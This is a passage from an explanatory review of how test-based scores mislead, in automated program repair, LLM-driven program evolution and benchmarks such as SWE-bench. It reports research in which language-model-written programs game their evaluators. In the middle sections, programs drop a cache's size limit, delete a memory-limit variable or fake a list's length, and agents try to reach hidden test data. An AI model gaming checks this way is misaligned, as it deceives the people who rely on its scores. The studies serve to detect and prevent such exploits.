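The students' repairs also overfitted. They had a written description of the task but couldn't see the instructor's tests. After each submission, they learned only how many tests their program had passed. Their final programs often passed all of those tests but failed some of the generated ones. The students' median result was slightly better than either tool's, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant.

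People can also overfit a program to its tests if they keep editing it until the number of passed tests stops rising. But beginners in a first programming course are a low standard for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the tools would match experienced developers.

#### Two attempted remedies

GenProg's developers had suggested that trimming a patch to its essential edits would reduce overfitting, since a small change has less room for special cases. Smith and colleagues compared trimmed and untrimmed patches and found no difference. They also combined at least three patches for the same bug by taking the majority output. This did not significantly improve GenProg's results, and it improved TrpAutoRepair's only negligibly when the generated tests had guided the repair. Voting works only if the patches contain different errors, and patches that have passed the same tests often contain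 the same ones.

#### What small programs can show

The reference solutions are 13 to 24 lines long and the suites have six to ten tests, so the 75% figure is weak evidence about large programs with thousands of tests. Almost any edit to a short program affects its main result, while a large program has many features that an edit could damage without affecting the feature under repair. The study's strength is that it changed one factor at a time over many attempts, which is rarely possible with real software. Its main result, that plausible patches often fail independent tests, agrees with what Qi and colleagues found in large programs.

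### Does solving for a repair avoid the problem?

GenProg's poor results could be due to random edits rather than to the tests. Another family of tools calculates a repair instead of guessing one. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, tested four such methods, three of them versions of a tool called Angelix. Angelix works backwards from the tests:

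1. It picks a suspicious expression, such as the condition of an `if`, and treats its value as unknown.
2. It runs the program on a few of the tests and works out which values of the expression would make them pass. The technique is called symbolic execution, because the program runs with symbols in place of some of its values.
3. It asks a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to build an expression that produces the required values. The solver can use the program's variables and operators, and it keeps as much of the original expression as possible.
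4. It runs the patched program on the whole suite. If a test fails, Angelix adds it to the tests used in step 2 and tries again at another place in the program.

The solver's answer is certain to satisfy the conditions, but the conditions come from the tests. In an example from Le and colleagues, a test has x = 1 and y = 2 and requires the result 1, so both `y - x` and `x` are valid answers. If the original expression was `x - y`, Angelix would prefer `y - x` because it keeps the minus sign. For x = 1 and y = 5, the two answers would give 4 and 1, and the test does not show which is right.

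Le and colleagues used a subset of the same student programs and 651 faulty programs from Codeflaws, a collection of programming contest entries. Codeflaws also provides two test suites for each program, with about three tests for making the repair and 40 for judging it. The table gives the number of plausible patches each method found and the share that failed at least one held-out test.

| Method | Student programs: patches | Share that overfit | Codeflaws: patches | Share that overfit |
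|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 81 | 75% | 81 | 54% |
| Angelix with the CVC4 solver | 71 | 80% | 91 | 84% |
| Angelix with the Enumerative solver | 59 | 81% | 92 | 87% |
| SemFix, an older tool | 99 | 87% | 56 | 68% |

More than half of the plausible patches were wrong on both sets of programs and with all four methods. The problem therefore doesn't depend on evolution or random edits. A solver that returns the first expression to fit the tests can produce a wrong patch for the same reason as a search that returns the first patch to pass them.

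A single test can change the quality of a repair. In one of the student programs, Angelix repaired a median function using conditions it had worked out from one test, (6,2,8), and the patch failed on (8,2,6). When Angelix was given more of the instructor's tests, it also used (8,2,6) and found a patch that passed all the held-out tests.

Le and colleagues nevertheless report that larger suites made little difference to the share of patches that overfit, and suggest that constraint-based tools may be safer than tools like GenProg when good tests are scarce. Their figures support this only weakly. On Codeflaws, 88% of Angelix's patches overfit with a quarter of the tests, 79% with three quarters and 54% with all of them, though the figures for the smaller suites combine five random samples.

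The two studies also measured overfitting differently. Smith and colleagues measured how many held-out tests a patch passes, while Le and colleagues counted a patch as overfitting if it failed even one. If extra tests cut a patch's held-out failures from five to one, the first measure would rise, but the patch would still count as overfitting under the second.

The source of the tests affected overfitting for only some methods. Angelix and SemFix overfitted about as often when repairing the student programs with the generated suites as with the instructor's. For the CVC4 and Enumerative solvers, the share of repairs that overfitted rose from about 80% with the instructor's suites to 95% with the generated ones. Le and colleagues can't explain the difference.

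The researchers also tried three versions of the method on nine bugs in real Java software, and for each bug at least one version produced the same fix as the developers. This shows that constraint-based repair can work outside homework and contests. But they needed bugs with fixes short enough to compare by hand, and nine such bugs can't show how often the method would succeed on ordinary ones. A developer would also have to know which of the three patches to trust. Choosing the patch that most versions agreed on was right more often than relying on any one version, but for one bug two versions produced the same wrong patch.

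### When is an imperfect patch good enough?

In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues say GenProg's main contribution was to show that a program could automatically generate useful patches for real bugs in software people use. They consider the details of its algorithm less important. They accept that tests describe only part of what a program should do, but chose them because almost every project has some, while few have a formal specification.

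Many evaluations now judge a patch by comparing it with the fix that a human developer wrote. Le Goues and colleagues think this is probably too strict, because there are many ways to fix a bug. For example, a GenProg patch stopped an attack on openldap, a directory server, by removing a faulty loop that handled very large request tags. The patched program can handle tags only up to 127, a limit that the developers' fix doesn't have. But openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

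They also argue that losing a feature can be acceptable. In an earlier experiment, they simulated a web server with a security hole in a php function that replaces text. One GenProg patch closed the hole but also stopped the function from replacing single characters. When they replayed 12,000 past php requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Such a patch may well be better than none if an attack is under way and no developer is available.

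This is a fair objection to counting every difference from the developers' fix as a failure, but it doesn't justify most of the 55 reported repairs. Qi and colleagues had a test that each rejected patch failed, and patches that break decompression or reopen a security hole are wrong by any reasonable standard. The web server experiment also measured ordinary traffic to only one site. Another site might rely on replacing single characters in every request, and its owner would get no warning from the test suite.

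The harm a wrong patch does also depends on whether a person checks it. GenProg's developers originally expected to show patches to programmers as suggestions. They cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions from repair tools greatly improved people's chances of fixing a bug, compared with having only the tests. Overfitted suggestions reduced their chances, but by less than correct ones raised them. A tool can therefore be useful even if some of its patches are wrong, as long as enough of them are right. From talking with developers in industry, Le Goues and colleagues have the informal impression that developers have become more willing to correct slightly wrong suggestions since language models became popular.

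The field has changed a lot since 2012. Many newer tools use machine learning instead of copying existing code, and Facebook has used the repair tools SapFix and Getafix in its own development. Researchers also check patches more carefully, with held-out tests, generated tests and comparisons with human fixes. Qi and colleagues received an award in 2025 for the influence of their study. It began as a paper about a new repair algorithm, but reviewers' comments led them to concentrate on plausible and correct patches.

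Tests are still the standard way to decide whether a repair has worked, including when a language model repairs a bug from a written report. Unlike GenProg, such a model can read a description of what the program should do.

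## Does it still happen when language models write the candidates?

It still happens, because the search still chooses among candidates by score, even though a language model usually proposes better ones than random editing does. Programs evolved this way have crashed on valid inputs, run much slower than the code they replaced, and earned high scores by skipping part of the task. Their improvements are most likely to carry over to new inputs that resemble the evaluator's own.

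### What does a language model change?

GenProg could only delete or copy code already in the program, whereas a language model can write a new algorithm, sometimes with an idea from another field. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source evolution systems on ten research problems in computer systems. One evolved program used Hamilton's method, an 18th-century rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states, to decide how many copies of each part of a large AI model to run. Another used a voting scheme to order database transactions.

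Across the ten problems, GPT-5's programs averaged 461 lines and Gemini 3.0's averaged 289. Longer programs give a reader more to check, though length isn't a fault in itself. On one problem, about controlling network traffic, GPT-5's longer programs contained memory errors that Gemini's shorter ones did not.

A language model can also be told how its programs will be scored. Cheng and colleagues recommend putting the evaluation criteria in the prompt, because vague prompts produce many failed programs. A random edit can exploit a gap in the evaluator only by luck, whereas a model given the criteria can write code aimed at the score. The resulting programs may look the same, so a high score from a broken program doesn't show that the model used the criteria to find the gap.

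### Thirty evolved programs against the originals

Zhou and colleagues found the 49 weaknesses mentioned earlier with AIChilles, their tool for comparing evolved programs with the human-written ones they replace. They used five tasks: ordering database transactions, balancing the load inside a large AI model, sending data between clouds, reordering tables before an AI model reads them, and placing AI models on graphics processors. Three systems (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) evolved a program for each task, once with GPT-5 and once with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers tested the highest-scoring program from each of these 30 combinations.

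Most of the weaknesses were in running time or memory use, and these counted only if the evolved program exceeded the original by a chosen factor. In the rest, the evolved program crashed or returned an invalid result where the original succeeded, or it produced a lower-quality solution.

AIChilles works in four steps:

1. It extracts from the evaluator the settings that describe an input, such as the number of processors. A language model then works out which combinations are valid, and the tool checks them by running the original program.
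2. A separate language model agent for each kind of weakness alters the inputs to make the evolved program do worse than the original.
3. The tool counts how often each line of the evolved program runs and favours inputs that produce a new pattern, so that it doesn't keep finding the same fault.
4. It groups the bad inputs by the function that dominates the run. Each group counts as one weakness, so two faults in the same function may count only once.

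The original program serves as the oracle, so nobody has to work out the right answers. But AIChilles can't find a fault that both programs share.

Simpler methods found far fewer weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested random testing, two other standard testing methods and a single language model agent, each with the same adjustable settings and the same six-hour limit. None found a loss of solution quality, and none found more than three running-time weaknesses in any task, while AIChilles found 12 for transaction ordering. A held-out suite of random inputs could therefore miss most of these weaknesses. Some may also be rare in practice, since the losses of quality often depended on a particular combination of settings.

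The 49 weaknesses were unevenly spread. The transaction program by AdaEvolve and GPT-5 had nine, five in running time and four in memory. All six programs for placing AI models had at least one. Engram's programs had the fewest, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because Engram stayed closer to the original code. With only ten programs per system, the comparison is weak evidence that Engram is safer in general.

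The researchers shared their findings with the AdaEvolve and Engram developers, who acknowledged that a stronger search may more aggressively exploit an evaluator that rewards only the benchmark score.

### From 45 lines to 456

The placement task shows how a worse program can get a better score. A company runs many AI models on a cluster of graphics processors and has to decide which processor each model runs on. The evaluator calculates the pressure on each processor by dividing the demand on its models by the processor's remaining memory. A placement scores higher when the highest pressure on any processor is lower.

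The human-written rule sorts the models by demand and puts each one on the processor with the lowest pressure at that moment. It makes a single pass and takes 45 lines of code.

Engram and Claude Opus 4.6 turned this into a 456-line search. The new program tries several ways of ordering the models and several rules for placing them. After each complete placement, it spends up to 25 rounds moving or swapping models between processors, keeping a change if the highest pressure falls.

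The evolved program scored higher on the benchmark, as programs evolved for this task usually do. Cheng and colleagues tested six combinations of system and language model on the same benchmark, and all six averaged about 26.2, compared with 21.9 for the human rule.

But the extra work grows quickly with cluster size. Suppose each processor holds five models, and the evolved program tries every swap between each pair of processors, recalculating the pressure on all processors each time. The table shows how many pressure values each program would calculate.

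| Cluster | Human rule | One round of swaps in the evolved program |
|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 40 models | 320 | 5,600 |
| 64 processors, 320 models | 20,480 | 3,225,600 |

The evolved program needs about 18 times as many values on the small cluster and about 158 times as many on the large one. It may also repeat the round 25 times for each ordering and placement rule. Demand in a real cluster keeps changing, so a slow program may finish with a placement that is already out of date.

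The score didn't include running time, so the search could make the program slower without lowering its score. This is the opposite of the efficiency pressure described earlier, in which a search removes checks to save time. In both cases, the search improves something the evaluator measures by making something unmeasured worse.

The new placements can also be worse. Engram's program keeps a swap only if it helps immediately, so it can miss a better placement that requires going through a worse one first. OpenEvolve's 66-line program decides which model to place first by multiplying each model's demand by its size, although size isn't part of the goal. That worked on the benchmark, but it can do worse than the human rule on inputs with many small, busy models.

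Zhou and colleagues inspected both programs by hand and describe this loss of quality in each. But AIChilles recorded no loss of quality for any Engram program, so the tool may have missed some weaknesses, and the figure of 49 may be too low.

### A shortcut that crashes

On the load-balancing task, the evaluator did reward speed. Many large AI models consist of parts called experts, each of which handles some of the work. The program decides how many copies of each expert to run, so that no copy is overloaded. The original program adds one copy at a time, always for the expert with the highest load per copy. The version by AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks the experts once and then assigns up to 20 copies from that ranking.

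With eight experts and 288 copies, the ranking has only eight entries, so the program crashes when it tries to read a ninth. The original program handles the same input.

Ranking the experts only once can also spread the load badly. Suppose three experts have loads of 90, 10 and 10, with one copy each, and three copies are left to assign. The original gives all three to the first expert, cutting its load per copy to 22.5. A program that works down a fixed ranking gives one copy to each expert, so the first expert's load per copy is 45. The shortcut probably saved time, so the reward for speed may explain both faults.

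The transaction program with nine weaknesses stores every partial order it examines, so its memory use grows as the search goes on. One of its loops stops after a set number of failed attempts, but each success resets the count, so the loop can make many more attempts than the limit. The original keeps one partial order and tries a fixed number of options at each step.

### What happened when the search used AIChilles?

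Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies with AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6. First, they added a warning about the four kinds of weakness to the prompt, but the new programs still had at least one weakness on every task.

They then ran AIChilles on every candidate during the search, for 100 iterations each. They gave any candidate with a weakness a score of −100 and showed the language model the input that exposed the weakness. AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs. The table gives their benchmark scores, where higher is better except in the last row.

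| Task | Human program | Evolved | Evolved with AIChilles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Transaction ordering | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Table reordering | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Data transfer between clouds | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

For model placement, a gain of almost 20% disappeared. For transaction ordering, the gain fell from almost 50% to 3.9%, and for table reordering it roughly halved. Zhou and colleagues emphasize these losses, but the load-balancing score rose from 12% above the human program to 21% above it. Data transfer had no gain in the first place. The table gives only one score for each setting, so chance could account for some of the differences.

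The lost gains may still have been useful. A single bad input was enough to reject a candidate, however much better it did on others. A company with a small cluster might accept a placement program that is slow on large clusters in return for a 20% better score. To allow such trade-offs, the penalty would have to reflect how bad each weakness is and how often users would encounter it, which is much harder to specify.

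AIChilles had already guided the search, so it was also not a held-out test of the final programs. Its failure to find weaknesses in them is therefore weak evidence that they are sound.

### High scores for work not done

The programs in the AIChilles study mostly did their job but performed worse on some inputs. Other evolved programs have scored well without doing their job at all, because the evaluator didn't check whether they did it.

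#### The cache that kept everything

While an AI model processes a long prompt, it caches intermediate results for each piece of text, which can take up a great deal of memory. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that choose which cache entries to discard. The evaluator measured how well the model answered questions using the remaining entries.

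One edit removed the few characters of code that cut the selection down to the permitted size. The program then kept every entry, so the AI model lost no information and the score was high. A random deletion could have made the same change, so producing this edit doesn't require understanding the evaluator.

Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the evaluator. A program must now return exactly the permitted number of entries, without repeats, or it is rejected. Programs that keep or discard whole blocks can't always hit the exact number, so they get a looser check. As described, this check would still let a program keep everything unless another part of the system fixes the number of blocks.

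#### The load balancer that ignored 97% of the experts

In one search by Cheng and colleagues, a load balancer got a high score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

The paper also argues that computer systems are well suited to automated search because correctness is easy to check, for example by confirming that a load balancer has scheduled every task. Such a check is easy to write, but someone has to realize it's needed.

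Cheng and colleagues saw other exploits when the language model could rewrite a whole file. In the placement task, a program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In the data-transfer task, a program cut its costs by 90% by not sending some of the data. They report that exploits were more common and harder to spot with whole-file rewrites than with small edits, but they don't say how many they saw.

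#### The list with a false length

Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. The mathematicians frequently had problems with candidates that exploited the evaluator. One user reported that the system had created its own type of list and redefined its length. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets a value determined by the candidate's own code.

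AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but this exploit worked without any edits because the evaluator ran code that came with the candidate's answer and accepted the result without checking it.

Before each search, another language model reviewed the setup for known exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues found this useful, but new exploits still appeared during the searches. Their study relies mainly on interviews and messages and doesn't report what share of the experiments had this problem.

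Some gaps are hard to avoid because a search needs partial credit to make progress. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge in a geometry problem with as few cuts as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search almost no guidance. Credit for slicing most of the edges would have helped, but the mathematician pointed out that a 99% solution can look very different from a complete one. The AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit with a high penalty for each missed edge.

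### When the average improves but one case gets worse

A single score can measure the right thing and still hide a loss on some kinds of input, because it averages over many kinds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A probe is a small program that reads an AI model's internal signals, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard design, the attention probe, and had it search for better ones. They tested two of the resulting designs, an early variant and a main one.

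| Result on the test data | Attention probe | Evolved, early variant | Evolved, main version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.88% | 7.79% | 4.76% |
| Attacks missed in known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 42.28% | 11.28% |

Both evolved probes were much better at finding attacks in very long prompts and had lower overall error. But they missed far more jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers' training and validation data contained no jailbreaks, so they could not have detected the loss from those data.

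The overall error also counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. This weighting is reasonable for a product with many users, but a probe can get much worse at catching one kind of attack and still get a better score.

The search may not have caused the whole difference. A probe's results depend partly on the random numbers used in its training, and the researchers give no margin of error for the individual kinds of attack. They checked the overall result by resampling, and the main evolved probe beat the attention probe in more than 96% of comparisons. The evolved probe performed about as well as one the researchers designed themselves, which had an error of 2.64%.

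### When do the gains carry over?

In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) found gains that lasted on new inputs. In their system, language model agents edit a program, run their own experiments on it, then submit it for a score. The tasks included packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible as the items arrive, and choosing which job each machine in a workshop should do next. The agents couldn't see the evaluator's inputs, but they knew how the researchers had generated them. The researchers ran each task five times with each of three small language models.

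The bin-packing programs used 3.4% to 4.5% more bins than a theoretical minimum on the evaluator's inputs, depending on the model. On a standard set that the search had never used, they used 2.9% to 4.1% more, compared with 5.8% for a common hand-written rule. In the workshop task, job lateness was 82% to 85% of what it was under a published rule on the evaluator's inputs, and 84% to 86% on new inputs.

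These conditions were favourable because the new inputs followed the same patterns as the old ones, the score averaged over many cases, and each search scored only about 90 candidates. The earlier calculations also predict little overfitting under such conditions. The experiment didn't include other bin sizes or busier workshops, while AIChilles deliberately looked for inputs unlike those in the benchmark.

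Changing one condition can greatly lower a program's score. Poudel and colleagues first evolved their cache programs while discarding 12% of the entries. Their fourth version did well at that level, but it scored about 20 points below hand-written methods when it had to discard 25%, and about 40 points below them at 83%.

The researchers then moved the search to 83% and gave the programs different information about each entry. The final program beat the hand-written methods they tested whenever it discarded at least 75% of the entries, on two AI models and two prompt lengths. It did less well on a different kind of test, with questions about long documents. Evolution contributed little to this success, since the researchers' new starting program already scored about 91.2 and the search added about 0.2.

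Giving the model more information about the tests doesn't always help either. Cheng and colleagues evolved programs that schedule work on cheap cloud computers, which can become unavailable at any moment. When the model was given only the overall cost, the evolved program cut costs by 7.7%. Details of the five worst cases raised the saving to 13.0%, but details of every case lowered it to 10.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting.

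### What if an agent can look for the tests?

An agent that can run code may be able to find data that researchers meant to hide. In an early AgenticEvolve run, the agents were supposed to see only their scores, but a candidate found the training data through a file path in an error message. Peng and colleagues then removed such details from the messages and repeated the runs of that type.

In the final runs, agents still tried to reach hidden data through both their experiments and the programs they submitted. An audit found no successful attempt. A separate audit of the bin-packing and workshop runs, which predated the change to the error messages, found no access to the evaluator or its inputs. Leaked tests are therefore an unlikely explanation for the good results on those tasks. But the agents' code ran as an ordinary program on the researchers' computer, where rules forbade access to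 the hidden files but no technical barrier prevented it, so this conclusion depends on the audits having caught every successful attempt.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which agents could see the data used for scoring. In each of 12 problems, the agents had to find the equation behind a set of measurements, and they could calculate a candidate's score themselves before submitting it. The researchers then used hidden data to test whether the equation also worked for other values, including values outside the range of the visible data.

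All 12 of the agents' equations met the required accuracy on the hidden data. Only eight did when the researchers took away the agents' ability to run experiments and see the data. Access to the data therefore helped the agents find equations that worked on the hidden data, and they showed no sign of overfitting. One likely reason is that an equation could have no more than 30 parts and ten adjustable constants, which left little room to store individual answers. Each method had only one run per problem, so the difference could partly be luck.

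An equation could fit the hidden data almost perfectly and still be wrong. In three problems about materials, temperature and another input always rose and fell together in both the visible and the hidden data, so no test on these data could show how much each contributed. For one of these problems, the agents' equation had an error of about one part in a trillion on the hidden data, but its form was wrong. Its predictions could also be wrong if the temperature changed while the other input stayed fixed.

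## How far can test-based scores of generated code be trusted?

Test-based scores can separate strong coding models from weak ones, but they can misstate the share of a model's code that is correct by ten percentage points or more. They err in both directions, because some tests accept wrong programs and others reject correct ones. Researchers have documented both kinds of error in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of how well language models fix real software.

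### How a benchmark turns tests into a score

A benchmark gives a model a set of tasks, runs the resulting programs on hidden tests, and reports the share of tasks on which every test passes. The simplest score, pass@1, allows one attempt per task. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes.

Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy result, so researchers usually make a larger number, n, and count how many pass, s. If they picked k of the n attempts at random, the chance of getting at least one that passes would be

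1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k attempts come from the n − s failures. If three of ten attempts pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. OpenAI researchers introduced this formula in 2021, together with HumanEval.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. A larger k makes the resulting error worse. Suppose all of a model's programs for an exercise are wrong, but 5% of them pass the tests. Its pass@1 on that exercise is 5%, and its pass@100 is 99.4%.

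### Two errors that can cancel out

A model's score rises when the tests accept wrong programs and falls when they reject correct ones. The table shows how the scores of three models change if the tests accept 20% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones.

| Programs that are correct | Correct and pass | Wrong and pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 34% |
| 60% | 54% | 8% | 62% |
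| 90% | 81% | 2% | 83% |

The middle model's score is nearly right, although the tests misjudge 14% of its programs. The weakest model's score is 14 points too high and the strongest model's is seven points too low, so the measured gap between them is 49 points instead of the real 70. As models improve, wrongly rejected programs matter more, because there are fewer incorrect programs for the tests to accept. In practice, the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection also differ between models. Iyengar, for instance, found that incorrect programs from stronger models pass tests more often.

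### EvalPlus and the end of HumanEval

HumanEval's exercises originally averaged fewer than ten tests each. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues used a tool called EvalPlus to give them about 80 times as many. EvalPlus makes new inputs by altering existing ones, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list, and gets the expected answers from a reference program.

On the extended tests, the scores of 26 models fell, with the largest drop between 19% and 29% depending on the version of pass@k. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored below ChatGPT on the original tests but above it on the extended ones.

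By 2024, leading models were passing about 90% of HumanEval's exercises, so their scores were too close to tell them apart. Researchers still use HumanEval for experiments that need many tasks that take little compute, but they now compare leading models by having them make changes in whole software projects.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives an issue (a bug report or request posted to the project) and the project's code from before the developers resolved it, then writes a patch.

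OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests that a generated patch must pass. One set fails on the old code and passes with the human fix, so it checks whether the patch resolves the issue. The other passes before and after the human fix, so it checks whether the patch breaks anything. The developers wrote these tests for their own fix, and a different solution may contain mistakes that the developers had no reason to test for.

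Many results concern two smaller versions, SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. OpenAI selected the Verified tasks in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 79 entries on Lite's public leaderboard and 133 on Verified's by September 2025. Half of them came from companies.

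### Do passing patches behave like the human fix?

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the systems CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. Wang and colleagues also ran all the others, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passed. This lowered the systems' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points. One of the 68 changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encodes session data, so the existing function could no longer decode it. Benchmark designers can easily prevent such scoring errors because the tests already exist.

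The researchers then used differential testing, which means running two programs on the same input and examining where their results differ. Their tool, PatchDiff, works in four steps:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the code that a patch changed.
2. It picks up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly, preferring those closest to the changed code.
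3. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compares the generated patch with the human one and writes tests that should pass with one and fail with the other.
4. The tool runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards tests with unstable results.

PatchDiff found different behaviour in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Running all the developers' tests would have missed 83% of these.

Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so the researchers read 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. For example, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates for ordinary points when a setting called `evaluate` was off. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that case, so the library accepted points that did have them. GenProg's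 patches often removed a faulty check in much the same way.

If 22 in every 77 of the 260 patches are wrong, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests but were not flagged by PatchDiff's, which brings the total to about 97 wrong patches, or 11%. Wang and colleagues reach the same figure and estimate that these patches add a little over six percentage points to the systems' scores.

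This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all 51 were wrong, the share would be about 31%. Much of this uncertainty would remain even with better tests, because the issue descriptions often don't specify what the program should do.

### New tests and a faulty log parser

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked many more systems, 44 on the Lite leaderboard and 45 on the Verified one. Their tool uses GPT-4o to find where a new test belongs in a project and to write it. When the human fix and a generated patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were too weak.

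In one task, a plotting library had to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test had data missing from both inputs at once. A patch from IBM's system passed that test but failed a new one with data missing from only one input.

The researchers also found a fault in the benchmark's own code. SWE-bench runs the tests, then uses a small program called a parser to read the results from a text log. The parser misread results that covered more than one line. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting the parser changed the lists of tests for more than half the tasks in both versions.

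| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches found with the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches found with the corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| Total, counting each patch once | 176 | 169 |
| Changed leaderboard positions | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |

On Lite, parser errors account for only six patches that the new tests didn't also catch. On Verified, they account for 77 of the 169 corrected patches, so nearly half of the corrections there had nothing to do with weak tests. GenProg's inflated repair count also came partly from code that misread test results.

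Rankings changed mainly because the scores were so close, so the changes were less serious than they sound. No system on Lite lost more than 2.7 points. On Verified, Amazon's system led with 55.0% and devlo's followed with 54.2%. Amazon's then lost seven patches and devlo's lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

### Tests written against deliberately wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked more aggressively for weaknesses in the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems at the end of 2025 and used GPT-5 to write stronger tests in two stages.

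The first stage looks for code that the tests don't run:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the human fix and its tests, then writes more tests.
2. It rewrites any test that depends on an unimportant detail of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A technique called program slicing finds the lines that can affect the changed code, and the lines that the changed code can affect. To keep this manageable, the tool looks only within the same function or class.
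4. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs yet.

The second stage looks for faulty code that the tests run without detecting the fault. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the human fix, many with a subtle fault, that pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each version is wrong and relevant to the issue. If a wrong version passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it. If a correct version fails, GPT-5 relaxes the test responsible.

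| Tests added | Tasks on which a passing patch now fails | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| First set of new tests | 190 of 500 | 10.3 points |
| Also tests for code that nothing ran | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Also tests against deliberately wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the improvement came from having a strong model write more tests. Raising coverage added little, as expected given the weak link between coverage and fault detection. The deliberately wrong patches exposed weaknesses in another 53 tasks.

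The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. The old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.82, so most strong systems stayed near the top. The original top five were only 2.4 points apart. A score near 78% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so their order was already unreliable before the new tests.

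Some of the new tests may be too strict. The researchers read the tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks whose tests still depended on details of the human fix, and corrected those tests by hand. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. About a tenth of the tasks thus account for nearly a quarter of the rejections, and these rejections deserve more suspicion than the rest.

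One of the paper's examples is open to dispute. One Django task was to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The human fix converts the password to text first, a step that 25 generated patches omit. These patches passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed a new one that used a number. The researchers' summary of the task doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a reviewer could reasonably call either the patches incomplete or the new test unfair.

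### Why do the error rates differ so much?

| Tests or method | Patches from SWE-bench Verified | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the developers' tests | 877 passing patches from three systems | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff and manual review | The same 877 | About 11% |
| UTBoost's new tests | 584 passing patches for the 26 tasks it found weak | 15.7% |
| UTBoost's new tests, rerun by Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches from 30 systems | 1.0% |
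| SWE-ABS | The same 11,041 | 19.8% |

UTBoost's two figures differ mainly because the 15.7% figure covers only tasks whose tests had already proved too weak. UTBoost found no weakness in the tests for most of the 500 tasks, so its tests reject very few patches overall.

The other differences depend partly on what counts as wrong. Wang and colleagues called a patch wrong only when they were certain. The SWE-ABS study counted a patch as wrong if it failed any new test, and the human fix had to pass every new test. Many of the patches that Wang and colleagues couldn't decide about would probably have failed such tests. Their sample is consistent with a range of 11% to 31%, and the SWE-ABS figure of 19.8% is well within it.

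The systems also differed. By the end of 2025, the leading ones solved far more tasks than the three that Wang and colleagues studied. The additional tasks were presumably harder, and Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs are wrong more often on hard exercises. SWE-ABS also used a stronger model and searched specifically for gaps in the tests, so it would have found more errors even in the same patches.

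### When the tests reject correct code

Studies that start from passing patches can't find correct patches that the tests rejected. In February 2026, OpenAI looked for such patches by auditing 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any problem they reported.

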